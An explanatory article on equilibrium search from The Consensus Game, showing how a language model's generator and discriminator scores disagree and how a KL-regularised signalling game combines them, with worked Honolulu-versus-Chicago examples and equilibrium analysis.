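# Equilibrium search between a generator and a discriminator when a language model picks its answer

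## Why a model's answers and its judgements disagree

Equilibrium search is a method for choosing among a language model's possible answers to a question. It addresses a common inconsistency in which a model gives an answer and then rejects it when asked whether it is right. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating answering and judging as two players who are rewarded for agreeing, finding an equilibrium between their strategies, and using the result to rank the possible answers. The method does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

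### One model, two ways of asking

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

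A model's reply depends on its probability distribution over texts and on decoding, the step that picks a text from that distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Another method, which equilibrium search uses, is to fix a finite list of possible answers, called the candidate set, and rank them by some score.

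A language model can score Honolulu and Chicago as answers to "In which city was Barack Obama born?" in two ways. As a generator, it receives the question and gives each city a probability of being the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* gives the example of 80% for Honolulu, 10% for Chicago and the rest for other places. As a discriminator (some papers say validator or verifier), the same model receives the question and one proposed answer, with a prompt asking whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" as against "no".

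The generator's probabilities must add up to 100%, so a higher probability for Honolulu leaves less for the other answers. The discriminator judges each city in a separate prompt, so it could give "yes" a probability of 60% for Honolulu and 70% for Chicago. In this invented example, the generator ranks Honolulu first and the discriminator ranks Chicago first. Jacob and colleagues regard the two queries as conceptually equivalent, since both are meant to identify the right answer, but in practice they often give different results.

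### How often they disagree

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 and then called "7+8=15" false. Across five kinds of task, they found that GPT-4's answers and judgements agreed about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement ranged from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task that asked the model to write in keeping with an assigned persona.

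The best figures for the models that Jacob and colleagues used come from *Truth or Deceit?* by Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), who later designed a rival version of the game. They counted how often the generator's top choice differed from the discriminator's on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, open models from Meta with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
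|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 69.0% | 60.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.1% | 46.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 65.9% | 59.1% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 62.0% | 58.8% |

The average disagreement rate is 59.7%. Some of this comes from low accuracy, since two players who choose at random among four options disagree three times in four. On MMLU, the smaller model's generator is right 30.4% of the time and its discriminator 40.4%. Two independent answerers with those accuracies, whose mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, would disagree on about 74% of questions, not far above the 69% that Zhang and colleagues counted. The same calculation for the larger model on ARC-Easy gives about 50%, against 46.1%. The generator and discriminator therefore agree only a little more often than independent answerers would. This is encouraging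 for combining them, since nearly independent errors tend to cancel. It also means that almost any sensible way of combining their scores might help, whether or not it uses a game.

Comparing only the top choices ignores the other candidates. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, which measures whether the generator's and discriminator's scores rise and fall together across all candidate answers. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and computes the correlation between the two sets of values, where 100 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means none. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model released in 2024, the correlation was 76.4 on naming the category of a thing and 58.4 on finding a synonym that fits a sentence. It was much lower on trivia questions (19.4) and on predicting the last word of a passage (6.1).

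Those four numbers are not quite comparable. The trivia and last-word sets contain only correct answers, while the other two mix right and wrong answers, which raises the correlation whenever both modes can distinguish right from wrong. Restricted to correct answers, the first two figures, which come from the mixed sets, drop to 54.8 and 32.8. In one example, the model's most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" to "Do you think olives are fruit?"

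Larger and newer models still show the gap. Using a similar measure, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, found a correlation of 34.1 for Gemma-4-31B on candidate solutions to programming exercises. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When the question already contained a score, the model accepted the true one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it checked one true and one false score for the same game, and its errors on the two were independent, it would accept only the true score in 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

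*UQ* (2025), a benchmark built from unsolved questions, found that the gap between models' ability to answer questions and their ability to judge answers widened as models became more capable, though the trend was noisier when more models were compared. OpenAI's o3 was a better judge than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at answering.

### Why each mode goes wrong

The generator's main problem is that its probabilities must add up to 100% across all possible answers. It may split the probability among contradictory answers, so that none has a clear lead, or among different wordings of the same answer. If the model gives "Honolulu" 30%, "Honolulu, Hawaii" 25% and "Chicago" 35%, the most likely string is wrong, even though the right city has 55% of the probability in total. In a medical example from Rodriguez and colleagues, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are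 equally correct names for the same condition. A good discriminator should accept both, but a generator shouldn't be expected to score them equally, because one is far more common.

A simple way to correct for wording is to subtract, from each answer's log-probability, the log-probability of the same text with no question in front of it. For Gemma-2-9B, on a task of following written instructions, this raised the correlation between the modes from 16.3 to 44.0 without any training. It also raised the chance that a correct response outscored an incorrect one from 57.5% to 81.0%. Much of the apparent disagreement on that task came from how common the text was and had little to do with what the model could tell about correctness. However, the correction does not reliably raise the correlation. On the programming exercises, it separated right programs from wrong ones better but lowered the correlation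 from 34.1 to 22.4.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more basic argument that generating an answer is harder than judging one. To produce a valid answer, a model must implicitly judge every alternative, such as the 364 wrong dates for a person's birthday. They turn a model into a classifier by calling a text valid when the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, and they test this classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are often small.

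This result does not imply that the discriminator will beat the generator. The classifier in the proof compares the model's own probability for a text with a threshold. A discriminator instead uses the model's answer to a separate yes-or-no prompt, which can be wrong. On ARC-Easy, the LLaMA-7B discriminator picked the right option 52.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the generator.

A model's answers and judgements can also disagree because of how it was trained. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated material better than production did. The researchers then rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, without stating that the old one was false. The generator switched to the new answer, but the discriminator still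 accepted the old one as well.

The discriminator also has weaknesses, and poor calibration is the most troublesome when its scores are used as numbers. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are right, and likewise for other scores. A discriminator that scores nearly everything at 95% may still rank the candidates correctly, but its scores don't mean the same thing as the generator's, so multiplying or averaging the two can give meaningless results. In the extreme case, a judge accepts every answer. Li and colleagues saw that such a judge would look perfectly consistent, so on some tasks they asked the generator for a deliberately wrong answer half the time and checked whether the judge rejected it. Recent models still have a milder bias towards "yes". In the study by Davidson and colleagues, OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both true and false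 statements when given more reasoning effort.

Any single measurement of the gap also depends partly on how the prompts are worded. When Rodriguez and colleagues reworded the prompts of their category test, Gemma-2-2B's correlation went from 76.4 to 78.0 with one variant, 68.4 with another and 53.6 with a third, even though the facts being tested were the same.

### Games and signals

Game theory can describe two parties whose choices depend on each other. A game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation they might face, possibly by assigning probabilities to actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can increase their payoff by changing only their own strategy.

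The relevant game is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis studied in 1969 to explain how words could come to have meanings. One player knows something and sends a message, and the other sees only the message and has to act on it. For example, a lookout learns whether an enemy is coming by land or by sea, each equally likely, and hangs out one lantern or two. A captain sees the lanterns and sends the troops to the road or to the harbour. Both earn 1 if the troops go to the right place and 0 otherwise. The table gives their average payoff, which is the same for both, under three strategies each.

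| Lookout's strategy | Captain: one means land, two means sea | Captain: one means sea, two means land | Captain: always the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| One for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Always one lantern | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The top-left cell is a Nash equilibrium, since either player would lose by switching alone. So is the middle cell, where the players share the reversed code and earn the same payoff. The bottom-right cell is also an equilibrium, but a poor one. The lookout's lanterns carry no information, the captain ignores them, and neither player can do better by switching alone.

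In the consensus game, the generator sends a candidate answer to signal either "correct" or "incorrect", and the discriminator guesses which signal was intended. The problem is that the discriminator can guess right every time even if the labels are reversed, with both players treating "Chicago" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one.

Experiments therefore have to test whether making the two modes agree also makes the answers truer. Agreement is no improvement if the discriminator is brought into line with a mistaken generator, and one study gives some reason for caution. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models generate material and then judge it, and compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even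 after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Ten models are thin evidence for a general law, and the link vanished when they compared concepts within a single model, which is closer to equilibrium search. The study does show that consistency is a poor stand-in for accuracy when choosing between models.

In debate, several copies of a model exchange written arguments before settling on an answer. Jacob and colleagues suggest that one can view equilibrium search as a variant of debate that takes place inside the calculation instead of in language. The generator and discriminator adjust their probabilities in response to each other without exchanging reasons.

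## Collecting candidate answers and scoring them in two ways

Equilibrium search can only rank answers it is given, so the first step is to collect candidates. For a multiple-choice question, these are the listed options. For open questions, Jacob and colleagues sampled candidates from the model, taking 10 per question on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 20 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each GSM8K candidate was a full worked solution, which the model wrote after seeing eight examples in its prompt.

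Two filters cut off unlikely tokens when the model sampled candidate answers. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest group of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the first three add up to 0.92, so the model picks among those three. Top-k sampling with k = 50 also limits the choice to the 50 most likely tokens. The filters keep out gibberish, but they can also remove a correct answer to which the model gives a low probability.

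The number of samples limits accuracy, because ranking can't select an answer that was never sampled. If the model gives the right answer in 5% of independent samples, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time and twenty will miss it 36% of the time. Sampling also produces different wordings of the same answer, which have to be merged or removed.

### The prompts

Write x for the question and y for a candidate. The method needs three scores for each candidate:

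1. P(y | x, correct), the generator's probability for the candidate when the prompt asks for a correct answer.
2. P(y | x, incorrect), the same probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer.
3. P(correct | x, y), the discriminator's probability that the candidate is correct. The rest of its probability goes to "incorrect".

The first prompt is the ordinary one, with the question followed by "Answer:". Jacob and colleagues made the second by changing only "Answer:" to "Incorrect Answer:". The discriminator judges one candidate at a time, as before.

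Jacob and colleagues used different wording for HHH, a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions about which reply from an assistant is more helpful, honest and harmless. One prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the other described it as the opposite. "Correct" therefore means whatever quality the two prompts contrast, which isn't necessarily truth.

A question with four options requires eight generator scores and four discriminator scores. Twenty sampled candidates require sixty scores, plus the computation needed to generate the candidates.

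### What access the scoring needs

The generator's score is the probability that the model assigns to an answer the user supplies, whereas a chat interface returns text that the model chose. To score "Honolulu", the user appends it to the prompt, runs the model over the combined text, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in "Honolulu". Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this.

The discriminator can reply with a single token, so it needs only an interface that reports probabilities for the first generated token. The same interface is enough for the generator when the options have letters, as long as it reports a probability for every letter.

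Commercial access has narrowed, at least at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom sampling settings. An older interface comes closer to what the generator requires. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes one option that returns the prompt with the output and another that returns log-probabilities, but it does not specify whether prompt tokens get log-probabilities too. However, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three models named in the interface's documentation.

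Some models between these two generations give partial access. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities for the tokens they generated. Asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives at each position often caused a server error. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, but OpenAI will retire it on 1 April 2027. This access is enough for a discriminator and for some lettered options, but not for scoring an arbitrary sentence.

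Reasoning models are also harder to score, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write first, and a single measurement covers only one such chain of reasoning. OpenAI lets users turn off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A user could instead ask the question many times and count the answers. With 100 runs, an estimate of a true probability of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.05, and rare candidates may never appear.

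### Turning the scores into starting policies

Here are some invented scores for the question about Barack Obama's birthplace, with only two candidates.

| Candidate | Generator, asked for a correct answer | Generator, asked for an incorrect answer | Discriminator's probability of "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Chicago | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The obvious way to combine the two modes is to multiply the first column by the third. Jacob and colleagues use this as a baseline and call it mutual information ranking. It gives Honolulu 0.24 and Chicago 0.35, so it picks Chicago, which is wrong.

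Equilibrium search normalises the scores first, which gives each player its starting policy. With v for the correctness signal, the generator's starting policy is:

π_G⁽¹⁾(y | x, v) ∝ P(y | x, v) / [P(y | x, correct) + P(y | x, incorrect)]

The superscript marks the strategy before the search. The sign ∝ means that a final step rescales the results to add up to 1 across the candidates. For the signal "correct", the division gives Honolulu 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429 and Chicago 0.70 / 1.30 = 0.538, and rescaling turns these into 0.443 and 0.557. For "incorrect", the same steps give Honolulu 0.553 and Chicago 0.447. Chicago's lead under "correct" shrinks from 2.3:1 to about 1.3:1 because the model also tends to produce "Chicago" when the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

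The discriminator's formula divides across candidates instead:

π_D⁽¹⁾(v | x, y) ∝ P(v | x, y) / Σ P(v | x, y′), with the sum over all candidates y′

The final step rescales each candidate's scores across the two signals, "correct" and "incorrect". Honolulu scores 0.80 / 1.30 = 0.615 for "correct" and 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.286 for "incorrect", so its normalised probability of being correct is 0.615 / (0.615 + 0.286) = 0.683. Chicago scores 0.385 and 0.714, so its probability is 0.350.

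| Candidate | Generator's start, "correct" | Discriminator's start, "correct" | Raw product | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 0.443 | 0.683 | 0.240 | 0.303 |
| Chicago | 0.557 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.195 |

The normalised product picks Honolulu before the players make any moves, mostly because of the generator's normalisation formula. Normalising only the generator's scores gives Honolulu 0.355 and Chicago 0.278, while normalising only the discriminator's gives 0.205 and 0.245, which still ranks the wrong city first. The product baseline of Jacob and colleagues uses raw scores, so equilibrium ranking could beat it because of the normalisation alone.

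The discriminator's formula multiplies every candidate's odds of being correct by the same factor, the total probability of "incorrect" across the candidates divided by the total probability of "correct" (0.70 / 1.30 here). This compensates for a discriminator that is too lenient or too harsh, without changing the order in which it ranks the candidates. If a discriminator scores four options at 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93, normalisation changes the scores to 0.63, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.41. The wider gaps give the discriminator's slight preferences more influence when they are combined with the generator's.

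This step cannot make the two players well calibrated in the usual sense, though Jacob and colleagues say it does. If one of four options is right and the discriminator has no information about which, a calibrated score is 0.25 for each, but the formula gives each 0.50. That score suits a game in which "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely signals, but it is not the probability that an option is true.

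Comparing raw probabilities also causes a problem in the generator's formula. Almost anything can serve as a wrong answer, so the listed candidates may receive 90% of the model's probability under the first prompt and only 9% under the second. Chicago would still be ahead under "correct", but the starting policy would flatten to 0.489 and 0.511. Rescaling each prompt's probabilities over the candidates before applying the formula avoids this.

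On every benchmark except MMLU, Jacob and colleagues also divided the generator's probability for each answer by the probability of the same text after only the word "Answer:". If they did this under both prompts, the divisor cancels out of the starting policy and affects only the rankings that use raw generator scores.

### Why dividing by the "incorrect" probability helps

A generator's score depends partly on how common an answer's wording is, as with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A common phrase tends to score high whether the prompt asks for a right answer or a wrong one, so dividing the first probability by the second removes much of the effect. The division also reduces the penalty on long answers, whose probabilities are products of many numbers below 1 under either prompt. The resulting ratio mostly measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the prompt asks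 for a correct one.

Jacob and colleagues compare this with contrastive decoding, which favours text that is much more likely under a strong model than under a weak one. Here a single model fills both roles, so they call ranking by the generator's starting policy self-contrastive ranking. This ranking already beat the raw generator on most of their multiple-choice tests.

The division also discards information about how probable each candidate is. A candidate with a probability of 0.001 under "correct" and 0.0001 under "incorrect" has a ratio of 10 and outranks both cities in the example, even though the model would almost never generate it. Sampling candidates from the "correct" prompt makes such cases less likely, but using a printed list of options does not.

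In their 2026 work on aligning generators with validators, Rodriguez and colleagues derived the same correction from a model of a rational agent. Imagine an agent that is unsure which answers are valid. It assigns a probability to every possible answer key, where a key marks each candidate as valid or invalid. The agent can do three things:

- When asked for a correct answer, it draws a key according to its beliefs and gives an answer that the key marks as valid. Call the resulting probability of answer y p_G(y).
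- When asked for an incorrect answer, it draws a key and gives an answer that the key marks as invalid, with probability p_G′(y).
- When asked to judge y, it reports the total probability of the keys that mark y as valid, p_V(y).

The agent never offers y as correct under a key that marks it invalid. So p_G(y) equals p_V(y) multiplied by a(y), the average probability that the agent picks y when y is valid. In the same way, p_G′(y) equals 1 − p_V(y) multiplied by b(y), the average probability that the agent picks y as its wrong answer when y is invalid. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

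p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_G′(y)] × r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

The left side is the discriminator's odds that y is correct. The theorem holds exactly whenever p_V(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Rodriguez and colleagues then set the residual term r(y) to 1, which leaves the ratio of the generator's two probabilities. They reason that how common the phrase is should drive both a(y) and b(y). They use the resulting score in a training method called FLORA. The ratio ranks candidates in the same order as self-contrastive ranking, so the theorem, which came three years later, also gives a justification for the generator's starting policy.

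The candidates are ranked correctly as long as the residual r is the same for all of them, even if it isn't 1. Suppose exactly one of four cities is right, and an agent gives Honolulu 70% and the others 10% each. Asked for a wrong answer, it picks evenly among the three cities that its key marks as invalid. The ratio for Honolulu is 0.70 / 0.10 = 7, while the true odds are 7 to 3, so r is one third. The other cities have the same r, so the ranking is correct.

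A problem arises when r differs between candidates. For example, the model might generate a famous misconception especially often when the prompt asks for a wrong answer, which would make its r larger than the others'. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that r is intractable to estimate even on relatively simple examples, so it is hard to check how much it varies.

Real models are also less consistent than the agent in the theorem. If exactly one of two cities is right, a consistent agent's scores must all imply the same probability for Honolulu. The invented scores imply four different ones. The "correct" prompt gives 0.30. The "incorrect" prompt gives 0.60, since choosing Chicago as the wrong answer implies that Honolulu is right. The discriminator gives 0.80 when it judges Honolulu and 0.50 when it judges Chicago. One simple explanation for the raw product's error here is that it uses the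 0.30 but not the 0.60.

Rodriguez and colleagues are especially doubtful about prompts that ask for wrong answers. Developers put little effort into training models to give incorrect answers on request, so the probabilities from such prompts are probably a poor match for p_G′, especially in small models or ones not trained to follow instructions, such as the LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B models used in the original experiments. If the word "Incorrect" had no effect on a model's output, both prompts would give the same probabilities, so every candidate would get the same starting score and the generator's information about the answer would be lost.

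Their tests on newer models are more encouraging. They compared this correction with the simpler one from the previous section, which uses the same text with no question. The table shows how often a correct response outscored an incorrect one without extra training. The programming figures are for Gemma-4-31B and the others for Gemma-2-9B, both tuned to follow instructions.

| Task | Raw generator score | Corrected with no question | Corrected with a prompt for a wrong answer |
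|---|---|---|---|
| Following written instructions | 57.5% | 81.0% | 64.5% |
| Programming exercises | 65.7% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Naming members of a category | 66.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Asking for a wrong answer improved both the ranking and the correlation with the discriminator on all three tasks. On following instructions, though, its gain was less than a third of the simpler correction's. On the other two tasks, the differences between the corrections are within the margin of error. This suggests that the "Incorrect Answer:" prompt is a reasonable choice for equilibrium search but not always the best one. Equilibrium search has to pick one answer, but the percentages cover every pair of right and wrong responses, so they don't show how often a right answer comes first.

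## Writing the game and choosing among its equilibria

The starting policies record what each player believes before the other has any influence. The consensus game gives the players a reason to change them. One round goes as follows:

1. A fair coin sets the correctness signal v to "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees it.
2. The generator sends one answer y from the candidate set.
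3. The discriminator sees y but not v, and guesses v.

Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their average payoff is therefore the same:

u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | x, v) × π_D(v | x, y)

Here π_G(y | x, v) is the probability that the generator sends y when the signal is v, and π_D(v | x, y) is the probability that the discriminator guesses v given y. The ½ is the probability of each side of the coin.

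If the players in the Honolulu and Chicago example kept to their starting policies, they would earn ½ × (0.443 × 0.683 + 0.557 × 0.350 + 0.553 × 0.317 + 0.447 × 0.650) = 0.48. A discriminator that ignored the message and always guessed "correct" would earn 0.50. The players do slightly worse because the generator favours Chicago when the signal is "correct", while the discriminator favours "incorrect" when it sees Chicago.

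### Agreeing on Nairobi

As with the reversed lantern code, the players can earn the maximum payoff of 1 with the wrong labels. Jacob and colleagues give an example in which the generator sends "Nairobi" for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect", and the discriminator uses the same mapping to interpret the answers. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and the truthful code earns the same payoff.

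The payoff formula doesn't depend on where Obama was born. With four candidate answers, the discriminator can assign the labels "correct" and "incorrect" in 16 ways. Both labels occur in 14 of these, so the generator always has a suitable answer to send and both players can earn a payoff of 1. Honolulu is labeled "correct" in only seven of those 14, so agreement alone can't select the true answer.

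The game also has equilibria in which the answers carry no information, just as a lantern signal carries none if the lookout always hangs one lantern. These equilibria still give a payoff of ½, although Jacob and colleagues write that the players must agree on a code to get a nonzero payoff.

### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

To favour sensible codes, Jacob and colleagues subtract a penalty from each player's payoff when its strategy moves away from its starting policy. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which for a new distribution p and an old one q is

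D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under q. For example, if the generator's probabilities change from 0.443 and 0.557 to 0.991 and 0.009, the divergence is 0.76, using natural logarithms.

The regularised payoffs are:

U_G = u − λ_G Σ_v D_KL(π_G(· | x, v) ‖ π_G⁽¹⁾(· | x, v))

U_D = u − λ_D Σ_y D_KL(π_D(· | x, y) ‖ π_D⁽¹⁾(· | x, y))

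The generator's payoff includes a penalty for each of the two signals, and the discriminator's includes one for each candidate. The regularisation strengths λ_G and λ_D set the size of these penalties. Jacob and colleagues use 0.1 for both, so the generator's penalty for the move in the example is 0.076. This is small, since a single signal can contribute up to 0.5 to the payoff.

### Earlier and related uses of the penalty

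The penalty comes from work on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and usually need allies to win. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so they cooperate only through their moves. A program that learns by playing against itself may settle on conventions that no human uses. The Nairobi equilibrium is a small example of the same problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare the problem to language, where a program that learned to communicate with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

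The piKL algorithm is one way to keep a program close to human conventions. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to imitate human moves, then searched for an equilibrium with a KL penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from that model. With λ = 0.1, the player predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat a search with no penalty by about 5% on score and about 6% on predicting human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues later built two agents on a version of piKL that draws λ from a range of values. The agents ranked first and third by rating in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants.

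These results show that the penalty can steer a search towards existing conventions, but they are weaker evidence that it can steer one towards the truth. In Diplomacy, the starting policy described how people play, and staying close to it helped because the other players were people. The starting policies in the consensus game are the model's own scores, which include its mistakes.

*Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023), a closely related paper, makes the same contrast and uses the penalty to model how people interpret words in context. In its example, a speaker must pick out one of two colours for a listener. The pair could call the intended colour "blue" and the other "purple", or the intended one "purple" and the other "green". Both codes work, but the second breaks with ordinary usage, so the penalty pulls the players towards the words' default meanings.

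The method also reproduces the familiar inference that "some" means "some but not all". The word takes on this meaning at the equilibrium, even though its default meaning is compatible with "all". Across four sets of human judgements about such games, the method's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.960, compared with 0.951 for an established model called rational speech acts. Default meanings are a good guide in these games because words mean roughly what people take them to mean, whereas a language model's default answer to a factual question can be false.

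### The equilibrium conditions

At an equilibrium of the regularised game, each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Suppose the signal is "correct". Let q_y be the generator's starting probability for candidate y, p_y its new probability, and d_y the discriminator's probability of guessing "correct" when it sees y. The generator chooses the p_y to maximise

½ Σ_y p_y d_y − λ_G Σ_y p_y log(p_y / q_y)

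while keeping their sum at 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one candidate to another must bring no gain. The quantity ½ d_y − λ_G log(p_y / q_y) must therefore be the same for every candidate, which gives p_y ∝ q_y × exp(d_y / (2λ_G)). The same argument works for the other signal and for the discriminator, so the full conditions are:

π_G(y | x, v) ∝ π_G⁽¹⁾(y | x, v) × exp(π_D(v | x, y) / (2λ_G))

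π_D(v | x, y) ∝ π_D⁽¹⁾(v | x, y) × exp(π_G(y | x, v) / (2λ_D))

Each final probability is the starting probability times an exponential factor that grows with the other player's probability. With λ = 0.1, the exponent is five times the other player's probability, so the factor lies between 1 and e⁵, or about 148. With λ = 1, the factor would lie between 1 and 1.65, and neither player would move far from its starting probabilities. These numbers depend on the scale of the payoffs, so the λ of 0.1 that worked in Diplomacy is no guide to the right value here.

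The second condition also determines how the discriminator labels an answer it never receives. If the generator never sends "I'm not sure" under either signal, both factors equal 1 and the discriminator keeps its starting probability for that answer. In the game without a penalty, the discriminator could label an unused answer in any way.

Each condition depends on the solution to the other, so a computer has to approach an equilibrium by repeated updates. There may be more than one equilibrium.

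### Several equilibria can survive the penalty

Jacob and colleagues do not calculate how many equilibria remain, but the conditions give the answer in a small case. Take two candidates, Honolulu and Chicago, and neutral starting policies in which every probability is 0.5. Use the same λ for both players, and define two gaps:

- a is the generator's probability of sending Honolulu minus its probability of sending Chicago, when the signal is "correct".
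- b is the discriminator's probability of guessing "correct" on Honolulu minus the same probability on Chicago.

The generator's condition makes its odds of Honolulu over Chicago exp(b / (2λ)). Two probabilities that add up to 1 and have odds r differ by (r − 1) / (r + 1), which equals tanh(½ log r). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Doing the same for the discriminator gives a pair of equations:

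a = tanh(b / (4λ)) and b = tanh(a / (4λ))

One solution is a = b = 0, where the players stay undecided. The curve has a slope of 1 / (4λ) at zero and flattens on both sides, so other solutions exist if and only if that slope is greater than 1. The equilibrium is therefore unique when λ is at least 0.25, and not otherwise.

At λ = 0.1 the slope is 2.5, and there are two further solutions, with both gaps at 0.986 or both at −0.986. Each player puts 99.3% probability on Honolulu as the correct answer in the first solution, and on Chicago in the second. A λ of 0.2 also gives one equilibrium favoring each city, but with a probability of only about 86%.

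This is a known feature of coordination games. With neutral starting policies, the penalised equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose worse actions with exponentially smaller probability, and λ acts as the temperature, or amount of noise. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) defines a critical temperature above which coordination games with two players and two actions each have only one such equilibrium. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, studies the same tanh equation and proves a general condition for uniqueness. One of Wang's theorems, applied to the consensus game, guarantees a single equilibrium whenever λ is above 0.25, for any number of candidates and any starting policies that give every option a nonzero probability.

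If the two players have different strengths, a companion theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium when λ_G × λ_D is above 1/16. On the HHH benchmark, Jacob and colleagues also tried λ_G = 0.01 for the generator and λ_D = 1.0 for the discriminator. The product is 0.01, the same as with their usual settings, so the theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium in either case.

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that piKL's regularised equilibrium is unique in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but this guarantee does not extend to a game with a shared payoff. If the discriminator were instead paid for guessing wrong, the second equation would become b = −tanh(a / (4λ)), and only a = b = 0 would solve both equations. With a shared payoff, the game can have more than one equilibrium, because each player's lean towards a code gives the other a reason to lean the same way.

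### Honolulu and Chicago at λ = 0.1

Real starting policies are not neutral, and their bias can remove some equilibria. In the running example it is too weak to do so at λ = 0.1. Solving the conditions numerically gives two committed equilibria:

| | Starting policies | Honolulu equilibrium | Chicago equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator sends Honolulu for "correct" | 0.443 | 0.991 | 0.006 |
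| Generator sends Honolulu for "incorrect" | 0.553 | 0.009 | 0.994 |
| Discriminator guesses "correct" on Honolulu | 0.683 | 0.997 | 0.015 |
| Discriminator guesses "correct" on Chicago | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.987 |
| Shared payoff before penalties | 0.482 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Total penalties | 0 | 0.228 | 0.314 |

The Chicago column can be checked by hand. The generator's starting odds of Chicago over Honolulu are 0.557 / 0.443 = 1.26. The discriminator's gap between the two cities is 0.987 − 0.015 = 0.972, which multiplies the odds by exp(5 × 0.972), or about 129. The resulting odds are 162 to 1, a probability of 0.994 for Chicago. Although the discriminator clearly favoured Honolulu at first, the penalty does not stop it from accepting Chicago once the generator puts nearly all its probability there.

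In a third equilibrium, both players remain nearly undecided. This equilibrium is unstable because a slight preference for either city grows as the players respond to each other.

The penalty makes Honolulu the better of the two committed equilibria. Jacob and colleagues point out that the consensus game is a potential game, meaning a single function tracks every gain a player can make by changing its own strategy. Here that function is the shared payoff minus all the penalties, which is 0.76 at the Honolulu equilibrium and 0.67 at the Chicago one. But a Nash equilibrium only requires that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and moving from Chicago to Honolulu requires both to change. The equilibrium the search reaches therefore depends on where it starts and the path it takes.

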